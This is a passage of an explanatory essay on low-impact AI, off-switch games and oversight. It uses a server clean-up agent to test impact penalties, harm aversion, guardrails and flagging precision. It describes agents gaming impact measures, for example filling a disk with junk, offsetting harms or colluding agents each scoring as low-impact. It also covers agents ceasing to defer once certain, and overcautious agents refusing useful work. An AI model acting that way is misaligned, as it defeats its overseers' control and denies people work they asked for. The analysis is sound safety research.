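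"Inverse Reward Design" tested this in grids called Lavaland. The training grids were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test grids were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor reading for each terrain, including lava. In a harder version, it had only 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The robot touched lava in substantially fewer runs than one that took the reward literally. When two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, one reading it as grass and the other as the target, the robot went instead to the target on which both agreed.

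In the harder version, the results were about as good when Alice fitted her reward directly to the 50 numbers. They were much worse when she first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and based the reward on those labels. The classifier had no label for lava, so it had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava cell as a target. The server agent could have the same problem if a classifier sorted files into caches, logs and documents. A last surviving copy would get one of those labels, and the agent would lose much of its reason for doubt before it started planning.

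How cautious the robot is also depends on technical choices, such as how many sets of weights it samples and whether it takes the worst case separately at each step. Suppose one in ten of the plausible sets of weights makes lava terrible. If the robot draws ten sets, there is a 35% chance that none of them does, in which case nothing keeps it off the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking the worst case separately at each step was much more robust, because the worst case for each terrain could then come from a different sampled set.

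The robot also needs a zero point for measuring losses. Suppose clearing the logs is worth either 10 or 4, depending on which preferences are right, and clearing the caches is worth 5 either way. If clearing the caches is set to zero, clearing the logs scores +5 or −1, so a worst-case planner clears the caches. If clearing the logs is set to zero, clearing the caches scores −5 or +1, so the planner clears the logs. The planner favours whichever option its designers set to zero, even though the preferences are the same in both cases.

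Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points. When the zero point is the robot's starting state, a very unsure robot tries to stay where it is. Using typical behaviour from training as the zero point worked best in Lavaland, which they attributed to the similarity between the training and test grids. They expected the right zero point to depend on the situation.

### How much aversion is enough

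The robot that avoids lava would also avoid what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold" if gold was missing from its training too, because a worst-case planner can't distinguish unfamiliar opportunities from unfamiliar dangers.

A designer can have an agent optimise for something between the average and the worst case. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm an action does as how much worse off it leaves a person than some default action would have. In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients live, so an agent that maximises average survival is indifferent between the two. But the second treatment kills some patients who would have recovered without it, and they make up 10%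 of all patients.

One proposal is for the agent to maximise U − λh rather than U alone, where U is the person's utility, h is the harm and λ is the agent's aversion to harm. If λ is 0, the agent maximises average utility. If λ is 1, it requires two units of benefit for each unit of harm. In a model of drug responses built from trial data, this method gave doses that were significantly less harmful than the standard method's and no less effective.

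The table applies this to the address list and to a second change, repairing a backup schedule that the agent thinks is broken. The agent gives the repair a 90% chance of saving 50 minutes and a 10% chance of wasting 50. The default in each case is to leave the list or schedule alone, which scores zero.

| Rule | Delete the address list | Repair the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | +40 |
| Harm aversion, λ = 1 | −25 | +35 |
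| Harm aversion, λ = 10 | −250 | −10 |
| Worst case | −50 | −50 |

With λ at 1, the agent leaves the address list alone and repairs the schedule, which seems sensible. With λ above 8, it won't repair the schedule. With λ at 10, it would take a detour of about four hours to protect a list that somebody could rebuild in 50 minutes. The theory doesn't determine what λ should be, so someone has to decide how many useful changes they would give up to prevent one harmful change.

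The default also matters. Suppose that by default the agent does nothing, the disk fills up, and the owner of the address list loses 100 minutes. If the agent instead frees the space but deletes the list, the owner loses 50 minutes, 50 fewer than under the default. Under the basic definition, the agent has done no harm, so raising λ won't protect the list.

### Finding out before acting

An agent that can ask people, or that lets them stop it, can take its uncertainty into account without giving up every doubtful change. In the off-switch game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow the plan or switch the robot off.

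In Russell's version, Robbie is considering whether to book Harriet an expensive hotel. Robbie thinks the booking's net value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and +60. Booking it immediately is worth 10 on average, and dropping the idea is worth 0. If Robbie waits, there is a 40% chance that Harriet dislikes the plan and stops it, which is worth 0, and a 60% chance that she lets it go ahead, which is worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 18, or 8 more than booking immediately.

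If U is the value of the action and the person always decides correctly, the gain from waiting is the smaller of two quantities:

- the expected loss that a refusal prevents, E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0), which is 20 × 0.4 = 8 for the hotel
- the expected benefit that a yes makes possible, E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), which is 30 × 0.6 = 18

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot doesn't need a prior against change or an aversion to risk. An agent that only maximises expected reward would value an answer about the address list at about 25 minutes, because the answer would let it delete the list only if that would help.

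Asking can also let an agent make good changes it would otherwise reject. If the hotel's value ranged from −60 to +40, Robbie would not book it when deciding alone. By asking, it can book the hotel in the 40% of cases where Harriet would like it, which is again worth 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to using what inverse reward design infers, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up the idea.

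One of the two complications Russell adds is that asking has a downside, which the earlier expected-loss rule already included. If Harriet gets very grumpy about questions, he says, she shouldn't be too surprised when Robbie occasionally does something she dislikes.

She can also answer wrongly. If she does so with probability e, whatever the stakes, waiting is worth 18 − 26e, which is less than the 10 from booking immediately once e exceeds about 31%. In an extreme case from the off-switch paper, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. A reviewer who approves everything doesn't help either, because the hotel would be worth 10 on average with or without the approval.

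Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a gentler model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This suits a choice of hotel but is doubtful for the backup, because losing it could be extremely damaging and a reviewer who sees only a cryptic directory name can't know that the stakes are high. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic and shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who can't observe everything.

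The reason to wait also disappears as the agent learns. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* objects that once an AI has learned all it can about what we want, it has no further reason to let us correct it. Russell agrees that Robbie would eventually stop deferring to Harriet, but thinks this is harmless if Robbie's prior gave her real preferences some probability, because Robbie would then become more accurate as it became more certain. If the prior had ruled those preferences out, Robbie could become just as certain of something false. It might conclude, for instance, that the hotel is worth between +5 and +15 to Harriet when she actually hates it. Robbie would then gain nothing by waiting, and if a question took up any of her time, it would book the hotel without asking.

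## The case for measuring impact directly

An impact measure might restrain even a robot that is wrongly certain Harriet will like the hotel, because the score doesn't depend on what the robot believes about her.

### Why Yudkowsky wants an explicit measure

Arbital's low-impact page describes an agent that changes fewer variables of every kind, so that it also disturbs fewer of those that nobody thought to protect. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, enchanted brooms multiply and keep pouring water into a cauldron that is already full. An agent that wanted to fill the cauldron with as little impact as possible would stop once it was full, without needing to know that people dislike floods.

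Yudkowsky hoped that low impact would have a simpler core than badness. He would also count it as a success, though a more nerve-racking one, if researchers could train an AI to make minimal-impact plans without defining low impact. He and Christiano both leave room for learning, but they differ over whether the agent should learn low impact in its own right or pick it up while learning to predict objections.

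In his replies to Christiano on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky gave two further reasons. First, early powerful systems will probably be limited, partly because their developers won't want to make them so intelligent that all the learning can be taken for granted. Christiano's argument needs a learner good enough to find the concept of a big change and use it well. Second, working on that concept explicitly would improve the chances that a more limited learner acquires it.

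The other reason is that researchers could check a measure they understand before relying on it. Suppose a team knows that its server agent measures impact by lost options. Before giving the agent access to the backup-retention settings, the team can work out whether shortening the retention period would count as a loss. If the agent instead relied on a trained flagger whose rule nobody knows, the team could only test the flagger on examples and hope that any new ability resembles them.

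Christiano had described the question of which parts are hard to learn as empirical. Yudkowsky (2016) was nervous about whether anyone could answer it in time, because a toy system might seem to have learned a concept perfectly only because its test problems were the same as its training problems. He did not object to pursuing both approaches in parallel.

The argument from checking applies only if low impact has a core that people can understand, and Yudkowsky's own page gives many reasons to doubt that anyone has found it.

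### Distance from doing nothing

The obvious measure of impact, the number of variables an agent affects, fails because every act affects everything, if only through the tiny gravitational pull of moving atoms. Every plan therefore gets the same maximum penalty, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. The measure might still pass tests if the agent has a crude model of the world, because the agent then recognizes only a few of its actions' effects and the penalty works. When the model improves, the penalty stops working, even though nobody has changed it.

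Arbital therefore considers measuring how far the agent moves the world. Let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing, π the agent's plan, and o the outcome:

impact of π = E[distance between (o | π₀) and (o | π)]

The distance has to make sense whether the agent thinks in terms of atoms, quarks or files. Yudkowsky assumes such a distance exists and asks what would happen if an AI tried to cure cancer while keeping its impact as low as possible. It might offset its success by killing enough people to keep the annual death rate unchanged. The server agent has a similar incentive. If it had done nothing, the disk would be full tonight, so once the administrator has confirmed that the two terabytes are free, the agent can lower its impact score by filling the disk with junk.

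The agent also has a reason to keep everything else as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that edits its programmers so that they act as they would have in that case, or that spreads across galaxies to keep matter where it would have been. On the server, the agent might cancel any job that could start only because there was free space.

Chaotic systems cause the opposite problem. Since a small disturbance eventually rearranges the whole atmosphere, an agent that has disturbed it at all would add little to its measured impact by steering a hurricane. Similarly, if one deletion changes the order in which thousands of queued jobs run, nearly every file written afterwards will differ from the baseline, and a second deletion adds little. Designers could count only the effects that the agent can foresee. Yudkowsky worried that this would permit an agent to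 release a poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt.

A penalty can also be too strong. He recalls a formula on a whiteboard whose denominator could come very close to zero, which would have made some improbable scenarios almost infinitely bad. Suppose a scenario's penalty grows tenfold each time it becomes half as likely. Each less likely scenario then adds five times as much to the expected penalty as the one before, and the agent will spend all its effort on making extremely unlikely disasters even less likely.

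Finally, Armstrong noticed that the comparison with doing nothing fails when there are two agents. Suppose two clean-up agents share the server, and each will take over the whole job if the other stops. The same files would be deleted without either one, so each scores its own impact as nearly zero.

### Many variables at once

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed that an AI maximise

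U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R is the impact penalty and μ sets how much the penalty counts. They wanted u to have an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach, so that no amount of success at the task could pay for an enormous impact.

Their baseline is a world in which the AI was never turned on. To make this a real possibility, the signal that starts the AI could pass through a noisy channel that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal arrives and ¬X the event that it doesn't. The AI should act so that the future given X looks much like the future given ¬X.

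In full physical detail the two futures always differ, so Armstrong and Levinstein would describe the world using millions or billions of unrelated variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the list of values these variables take in world w, the penalty could be

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

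The variables only need to be numerous and varied enough that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to care about the variables themselves or define them exactly. Using probabilities also helps when small actions can have large, unpredictable effects. An AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter might swing a very close election, but if it can't predict which way, the probabilities hardly change.

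The measured impact depends heavily on how the formula combines the differences. Suppose there are 40 independent variables, each equally likely to be high or low if the AI is off. That gives about a trillion possible lists, each with a probability of about one in a trillion. If the AI fixes the values of ten variables, the probability of each list that is still possible rises to about one in a billion. The largest single difference is therefore about one in a billion, even though the AI now controls a quarter of the variables.

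Adding up the differences over all the lists and halving the total gives 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the sum does detect the takeover. But it is too sensitive when there are many variables, because an AI that nudges each of a billion independent variables from a 50% chance of being high to 50.01% also scores about 0.998. Armstrong and Levinstein present the maximum only as one norm that could work, and mention softer versions. Choosing among the versions looks like a large part of the problem.

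Someone also has to set μ. The natural method is to start with a value so large that the AI does nothing and then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might jump straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Suppose a careful plan is worth 8 and has an impact of 10, while a reckless plan is worth 10 and has an impact of 11:

| μ | Do nothing | Careful plan | Reckless plan | Choice |
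|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | Do nothing |
| 0.9 | 0 | −1 | +0.1 | Reckless |
| 0.5 | 0 | +3 | +4.5 | Reckless |

No value of μ makes this agent choose the careful plan. As μ falls, the first plan an agent adopts is the one with the most task value per unit of measured impact. Tuning μ is therefore safe only if the measure assigns much more impact to bad plans than to good ones. The limit on u helps because it restricts how much extra task value a reckless plan can offer.

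Even a well-tuned AI of this kind may be unable to do much, because people would notice and discuss almost anything it did, and that is itself an impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting certain channels, such as the AI's messages, but this doesn't make the messages safe. In a more ingenious proposal, two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Alice calculates one coordinate and Bob the other, and each considers only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each counts as low impact, but together they deflect the asteroid. The scheme fails if either can see that the other is on.

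They acknowledged that repeated patching stops when people can no longer think of reasons why an idea is unsafe, which may be well before it is safe.

### Lost options and changed abilities

Later methods look at what an action makes possible or impossible. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, examined three of them. One is relative reachability, which penalises an action for making states of the world harder to reach than they would be if the agent did nothing. The penalty for lost options in Shah and colleagues' grid worlds was of this type. If reach(s) is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get to state s, and there are N states, one way to write the penalty is

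penalty = (1/N) × Σ over s of max(0, reach(s | do nothing) − reach(s | act))

Suppose the server holds ten files, each either present or absent, so there are 1,024 possible states. Deleting a cache that the agent can rebuild leaves every state reachable, so the penalty is zero. Deleting a file that nobody can recover makes half of the states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. The formula distinguishes the two deletions without any information about what people want.

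But it also gives 0.5 to deleting a crash dump (a record of a program's memory when it failed) that nobody will ever open. The penalty shrinks with each unrecoverable deletion, because fewer states are left to lose. The second deletion scores 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001, so an agent that had already deleted nine worthless crash dumps could delete the backup with almost no penalty.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with a set of n auxiliary goals, which are goals the agent isn't pursuing but could. If Q_i is how well the agent could achieve goal i after a given action, then

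penalty = (λ/n) × Σ over i of |Q_i(act) − Q_i(do nothing)|

Because the formula uses the absolute difference, gains count as well as losses. If the agent copies an administrator's password, no state becomes harder to reach, so relative reachability doesn't penalise this. But the agent can now pursue almost any goal more effectively, so attainable utility preservation registers the change. It would also register the two free terabytes, since an emptier disk helps with many goals.

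Here λ plays the same role as μ in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula. According to Schimpf and Fluri, Alex Turner and his co-authors proved that, under certain conditions, their method makes an agent choose unproblematic solutions before catastrophic ones. This guarantee is missing from the table above, and Schimpf and Fluri call it a very promising direction.

The third method, future tasks, rewards the agent for staying as capable of possible later tasks as it would be if it had been idle from the start. Schimpf and Fluri argue that a second, destructive AI could cancel this protection. If the second AI would have ruined everything while the agent sat idle, no later task would have been possible in that case. The agent then has nothing to preserve and goes back to maximising its original reward. The server agent could end up in the same position without a second AI, if the disk would have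 filled up and corrupted every database on it while the agent sat idle.

Schimpf and Fluri wanted a method that offers guarantees before its first use, works when the agent sees only part of a chaotic world, and permits large beneficial effects. They concluded that none of the three methods does all of this. Each has to learn what is reachable or achievable by exploring, so an agent exploring the real server could destroy the backup while still learning how destroying things affects its options. They gave arguments but no experiments of their own, and the only tests they found of relative reachability and future tasks were in small grid worlds. More recently, *Impact Regularization*, a reference entry last edited in December 2024, still listed how to define low impact rigorously as a question.

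### A set of goals in place of the unknown one

Attainable utility preservation is a form of caution under uncertainty. It is based on the idea that the reward function people really want, which is very hard to specify, is correlated with many other reward functions. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue those others has therefore probably kept its ability to do what people want.

Suppose that what people want is one of the n auxiliary goals and the agent considers each equally likely. With λ at 1, the penalty then equals the expected size of the change in the agent's ability to give people what they want, so the expected loss can't be larger than the penalty.

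Suppose there are ten goals and one is to restore the old customer records. Deleting the backup lowers the agent's score on that goal from 100 to 0 and raises its score on each of the other nine by 12, because there is more free space. Its average score rises by 0.8, so an agent that maximised the average would delete the backup. The penalty is 20.8, because the formula averages the sizes of the changes, whether they are gains or losses. In the previous section, an agent hesitated in such a case only if it had a pessimistic prior or an aversion to harm. Here the penalty makes it hesitate, and nobody has to say which of the ten goals is the right one.

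Armstrong and Levinstein had suggested something similar as an alternative to their billions of variables. Take a large set of utility functions, and call the AI low impact if learning that it was switched on would barely change the expected value of any of them. Leaving out a further condition about other known facts, the penalty is

R = max over u′ of |E(u′ | X) − E(u′ | ¬X)|

They proposed that the AI itself could select a set of utility functions likely to contain the ones humans actually have, or something close to them, with others added as a precaution. A measure built this way uses information about human values but doesn't require deciding among them.

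Attainable utility preservation has a different gap because it tracks only the agent's own abilities. If the server agent moves the research team's directory to a place that only the agent can read, the team loses its work. The penalty is still about zero, because the agent can do everything it could do before.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, had the agent consider how well others will do after it has finished. Their agent has a probability distribution P over value functions V, each of which rates how good a state is for somebody's future. Different V's can stand for different people or for different guesses about the same person. Ignoring discounting, an agent that finishes in state s′ receives

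α₁ × (reward for the task) + α₂ × Σ over V of P(V) × V(s′)

The two α's, called caring coefficients, set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to everyone else's. This version uses the average V(s′), so the agent is indifferent about the address list that staff are equally likely to need or to be better off without. A second version uses only the lowest V(s′). A third replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the agent is penalized for leaving others worse off but not rewarded for leaving them better off.

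With the previous section's numbers, the third version values deleting the address list at −25 and repairing the backup schedule at −5, although the repair is worth +40 on average. The agent would leave a broken schedule alone unless the administrator asked for the repair. That seems tolerable for a clean-up agent, since nobody asked it to look for other improvements. But as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge, the agent may still cause harm and then do just enough good to offset it. For example, it might delete a colleague's folder and then speed up her jobs to save her as many minutes as she lost.

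The agent may also prefer never to finish if it expects a bad verdict on its effects, because it receives that verdict only when it stops. An optimal agent will provably finish if every step has a negative reward, future rewards count in full, and some policy is certain to reach an end.

### How much the measure has to know about people

Suppose the backup and a crash dump are the same size and equally impossible to recover. Counting bytes or lost states can't distinguish them. An agent can tell them apart only if its variables or goals include something that depends on customer records but not on crash dumps. Whoever adds that is supplying a fact about what people care about.

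Choosing goals at random doesn't avoid this. If one goal in a thousand concerns the records, and deleting the backup lowers the agent's score on it by 100, the average change is only 0.1, which ordinary tidying could easily exceed. Using the largest change instead of the average would protect the backup, but it would equally protect the crash dump, because one of the thousand random goals may favour keeping it.

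Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty with effects that people want. He notes on the Arbital page that curing cancer lowers hospitals' incomes and raises the world's population, and that the AI shouldn't try to prevent either. If designers exempt everything that follows from completing the task, they also exempt self-replicating pink paint. Exempting only the acceptable consequences brings human values back in, and he concedes that this would lose the simplicity that made low impact attractive.

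Yudkowsky looked for a test that doesn't use values. Most ways of painting a car pink result in people noticing that it is pink, and very few result in machines that consume the neighbourhood. Perhaps the agent could allow only consequences that most ways of doing the task share. This works rather well for an agent asked to free two terabytes on a server, since almost any way of doing so lets stalled jobs restart, while few destroy the last copy of something. But an AI that shuts down a nuclear power plant should try to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown releases some. Yudkowsky thought a purely general measure would have difficulty distinguishing such cases, though he didn't rule it out.

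Schimpf and Fluri go further. Their three methods can't tell good large effects from bad ones, and they think an aligned AI might have to do something drastic, such as stopping others from building a dangerous AI. This is a serious objection to using an impact measure in an AI with that kind of job. The objection is much weaker for an agent that clears disks, because such an agent should stop if it is considering drastic action.

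Yudkowsky's best reply is that a limited task has a limited number of good consequences. Once the operators have said that people may notice they feel healthier, and that more people may be alive and using resources, the AI can minimise all other effects. The administrator could also permit stalled jobs to restart and programs to run slowly for a morning. This list uses human values, but it is short, and the administrator can write it before the agent starts. The administrator couldn't write a full list of what the agent mustn't damage, because it would have to include the backup that everyone has forgotten.

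If even that proved too hard, his fallback was to use the measure only to decide what to ask about. The AI would show its operators a plan's impacts in order of size, and a safe measure would ensure that they heard about every intuitively large one. The measure doesn't have to be as good for this, because a score that is too high leads to an unnecessary question instead of a failed task. A reader of Schimpf and Fluri's post similarly suggested that a safe AI should report a side effect it can't avoid and let a supervisor decide. Someone objected in reply that almost every decision has conflicting outcomes, so people would end up making nearly all the decisions.

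The server example shows roughly how much the fallback helps. Of the 1,000 proposed deletions, 600 were caches and 400 were other files, 10 of which people would object to losing. Suppose all the caches can be rebuilt and none of the other files can be recovered. If each deletion is scored separately, relative reachability ranks the 400 ahead of the 600 but doesn't order the 400 among themselves. If the agent asks about those 400 in random order, the administrator will on average reach the first objectionable deletion at about the 36th question and the last at about the 365th. To move the backup nearer the top, the agent needs some estimate of which of the 400 files people would mind losing.

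## Would most flags be false alarms?

When the server agent asks about 400 files and people would mind losing 10, 390 of its questions are false alarms. Yudkowsky expected a similar problem, on a larger scale, from any agent that relies on poor predictions. In his replies on Arbital's low-impact page, he argued that the false alarms could let a disaster through.

### The thousandth item

Yudkowsky called this an issue of prioritization. People can do only a limited amount of checking, which they must divide among everything that might need it. Suppose ten checkers can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting sloppy, for a total of 440. If the AI notices a catastrophic act but ranks it only 1,000th by probability of catastrophe, the checkers won't get to it. The act will then go ahead unchecked, provided the AI is allowed to act at all.

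Yudkowsky thought Christiano was imagining a few easy, obvious things to check. He worried that any procedure strong enough to catch the disasters would also produce a huge number of false positives, because the AI would lack the information and cognitive capacity to tell the difference. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an overview of the field's problems, likewise lists prioritizing what to ask as one of the standard difficulties of having an AI check with its user.

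With the numbers as given, an agent that waits for the checks avoids the catastrophe. A team that does 440 checks a day reaches the 1,000th item on the third day, or on the 25th if only a detailed check would expose the danger. The catastrophe can still happen if the agent stops waiting when the checkers go home. The checkers may also never reach the dangerous item if new items keep arriving above it. With 1,000 flags a day, the backlog grows by 560 a day. An agent that works around the clock could easily produce that many flags, unless its flags are precise.

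### Rare problems and good detectors

Precision depends on three numbers. Let b be the base rate, m the miss rate (the share of objectionable effects that the agent doesn't flag) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless effects that it does flag). Out of N effects, bN are objectionable, and the agent flags b(1 − m)N of those. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − b)N of them. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

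precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + f(1 − b)]

Suppose the agent considers 1,000 effects and people would object to 5 of them. If it catches 90% of the objectionable effects and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, it raises about 104 flags, of which 4 or 5 are correct. The table shows the results for other numbers.

| Base rate | Objectionable effects caught | Harmless effects flagged | Precision |
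|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 4% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.4% | 53% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Catching every objectionable effect barely improves precision, because the false alarms come from the 995 harmless effects. Flagging fewer harmless effects helps much more, but that improvement disappears if objectionable effects are rare enough. In the last row, only about one flag in 445 is correct, so Yudkowsky's ten checkers would work for a full day to find one real problem.

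Computer security faced this problem long before people worried about AI agents deleting backups. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare the detected event is. The paper describes a hypothetical small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records. If ten records count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, and 2 of them are break-ins.

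A detector that caught every break-in would still need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the site would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. The detection rate matters much less. If the detector with the 1 in 100,000 rate caught only 70% of break-ins, the share of its alarms that were real would fall from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

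When he compared these requirements with published tests, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. The ones that flagged anything unusual did worst. Some that matched activity against descriptions of known attacks came close to what he required, but in one large evaluation such detectors caught far fewer of the attacks that were new to them. An agent that flags every unfamiliar deletion resembles the first kind of detector, and one with a list of forbidden effects resembles the second.

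Axelsson's base rate was an educated guess, and he found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. He also stressed that nobody had proved the required performance impossible. Two decades later, in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher and colleagues (2022) still started from the relatively high number of false positives, and argued that researchers should analyse these as deeply as correct detections.

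Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log records while break-ins would probably not increase as quickly. Something similar could happen with agents. A more capable agent foresees more consequences of each action, and if most of the additional ones are trivial, the base rate falls. The agent would then need a lower false-alarm rate to maintain the same precision.

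### Five hundred sensible questions

An agent can be right to ask even when its flags have low precision. In the earlier expected-loss example, losing a folder that people wanted meant a loss of 1,000 minutes, a detour took 5 and a question took 1. Suppose the agent faces 500 big changes of this kind, each with a 1% chance of objection. Asking is still the best option for each one, so the agent should ask all 500 times, and about 495 of its questions will be false alarms.

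The difficulty starts when there aren't enough people to answer. Yudkowsky's checkers can each do 44 checks a day, so the table includes a budget of 44.

| Questions available | What the agent does | Expected loss in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Asks about everything | 525 |
| 100 | Asks about 100, avoids 400 | 2,105 |
| 44 | Asks about 44, avoids 456 | 2,326 |
| 0 | Avoids everything | 2,500 |
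| 0 | Proceeds with everything | 5,000 |

In the first four rows, nobody loses a folder they wanted, assuming that people answer correctly and the detours are harmless. Christiano's claim therefore holds for safety, since an agent that knows it can't tell the folders apart doesn't become dangerous when its reviewers are busy. Yudkowsky's claim holds for usefulness, because without reviewers the same agent loses nearly five times as much time. That comes to 2,500 minutes, or almost 42 hours, and the administrator wanted the space by evening.

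Loosening the rule to make the agent more useful can make it unsafe again. An administrator tired of an agent that avoids everything might let it proceed with whatever nobody has time to check. If the agent can ask only 100 questions, it would then make the other 400 changes unchecked, and people would object to about 4 of them. This is Yudkowsky's scenario, and it can happen even if the predictor makes no errors.

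Christiano's position also depends on the agent's probabilities staying above the threshold at which asking is worthwhile, about 0.1% in this example. If the item ranked 1,000th has a 0.05% chance of objection, the expected loss from proceeding is half a minute, and the agent deletes it without asking. People would object to about 5 of every 10,000 such deletions. That may be acceptable when a mistake means two days of recreating results. When a mistake would be catastrophic, the threshold has to be far lower, and the agent would again have to ask most of the questions.

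Working down a list from the most dangerous item is also a poor use of scarce questions. When an objection is almost certain, as with the folder in daily use, the agent should take the detour without asking. A question is most useful when proceeding and avoiding seem about equally good, which here happens at a 0.5% chance of objection. The agent should therefore avoid the most alarming items on Yudkowsky's list and start its questions further down. That makes better use of 440 checks, but it doesn't help the agent choose among 500 changes that all look the same.

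### Telling the cases apart

All 500 forecasts in that example could be perfectly calibrated and still give the agent no reason to ask about one change before another. The agent lacks discrimination, the ability to give objectionable effects higher probabilities than harmless ones.

A learner that barely meets Christiano's standard, by giving every big change the same 1% chance of being important, can't tell important big changes from unimportant ones. His argument gives some protection against a confidently wrong agent, but it doesn't show that the agent will raise fewer flags than an impact measure would.

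Designers can make the agent miss fewer objectionable effects by lowering the threshold at which it raises a flag, even if it gets no better at telling them from harmless ones. The agent then flags more harmless effects too. How many more depends on how well it can tell the two kinds apart.

To see how many false alarms strictness can cause, suppose an agent gives each effect a worry score. The scores of harmless effects form a bell curve, and those of objectionable effects form a second curve of the same width, centred on a higher score. The two curves are 2.6 standard deviations apart for the weaker predictor in the table and 3.9 apart for the sharper one. These distances reproduce the false-alarm rates of 10% and 0.4% used earlier. Each predictor again considers 1,000 effects, 5 of them objectionable.

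| Objectionable effects caught | Weaker predictor: false alarms | Precision | Sharper predictor: false alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 4% | 4 | 53% |
| 99% | 404 | 1.2% | 54 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 697 | 0.7% | 198 | 2.5% |

To catch 99.9% of the objectionable effects, the weaker predictor has to flag about 70% of all effects. The sharper one raises fewer than a third as many false alarms, but that is still about 40 for each correct flag. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the exact figures mean little, but they support Yudkowsky's suspicion about procedures "strong enough to catch the disasters". They also show that better discrimination can greatly reduce false alarms.

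Yudkowsky mentioned both missing information and missing cognitive capacity, which call for different remedies. If the backup and a worthless crash dump have similar names, sizes, dates and owners, a smarter agent that sees only those details won't be able to tell them apart either. It has to open the files or look for other copies. If the agent can read a note explaining what the backup is for but doesn't understand the note, a more capable model might understand it. Researchers have to measure how well current models separate such cases, and neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had measurements in 2016.

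### What an overcautious guarantee gives up

An agent could also deal with its ignorance by assuming the worst within reason. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies guardrails, which are checks that reject an action if it seems too likely to cause harm. The researchers wanted a guardrail that would work even though nobody knows which theory of the world is true.

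They compare the situation to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, it may outvote the member who correctly expects harm. If it instead always adopts the highest of its members' estimates of harm, its estimate can't be too low.

In practice some theories are much less plausible than others, and a far-fetched one shouldn't be able to veto every action. One of their guardrails therefore ranks the theories from most to least probable given the data. It keeps a theory only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate of harm is then

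bound = the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories it keeps

Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is smaller than δ times the probability the agent initially gave the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never too low.

Suppose the server agent has three theories about directories with cryptic names. The first, with 90% probability, is that they hold disposable output, which nobody would object to losing. The second, with 9% probability, is that they hold old logs, and deleting each one has a 5% chance of drawing an objection. The third, with 1% probability, is that they hold last copies, which people would certainly object to losing. Averaged over the theories, the chance of objection is 1.45%. If α is 0.05, the guardrail drops the third theory and its bound is 5%. If α is 0.005, it keeps the third theory and the bound is 100%, so it rejects every deletion.

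The guarantee requires a small α. If the agent initially gave the true theory a 1% chance and its designers want 95% reliability, α has to be below 0.0005, so any theory with a probability of 0.05% or more keeps its veto.

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails in a simple game with ten possible actions. Each action gives a random reward, and the agent learns from the rewards which actions pay best. But a reward above a certain limit causes an explosion that ends the game, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. A game lasts at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

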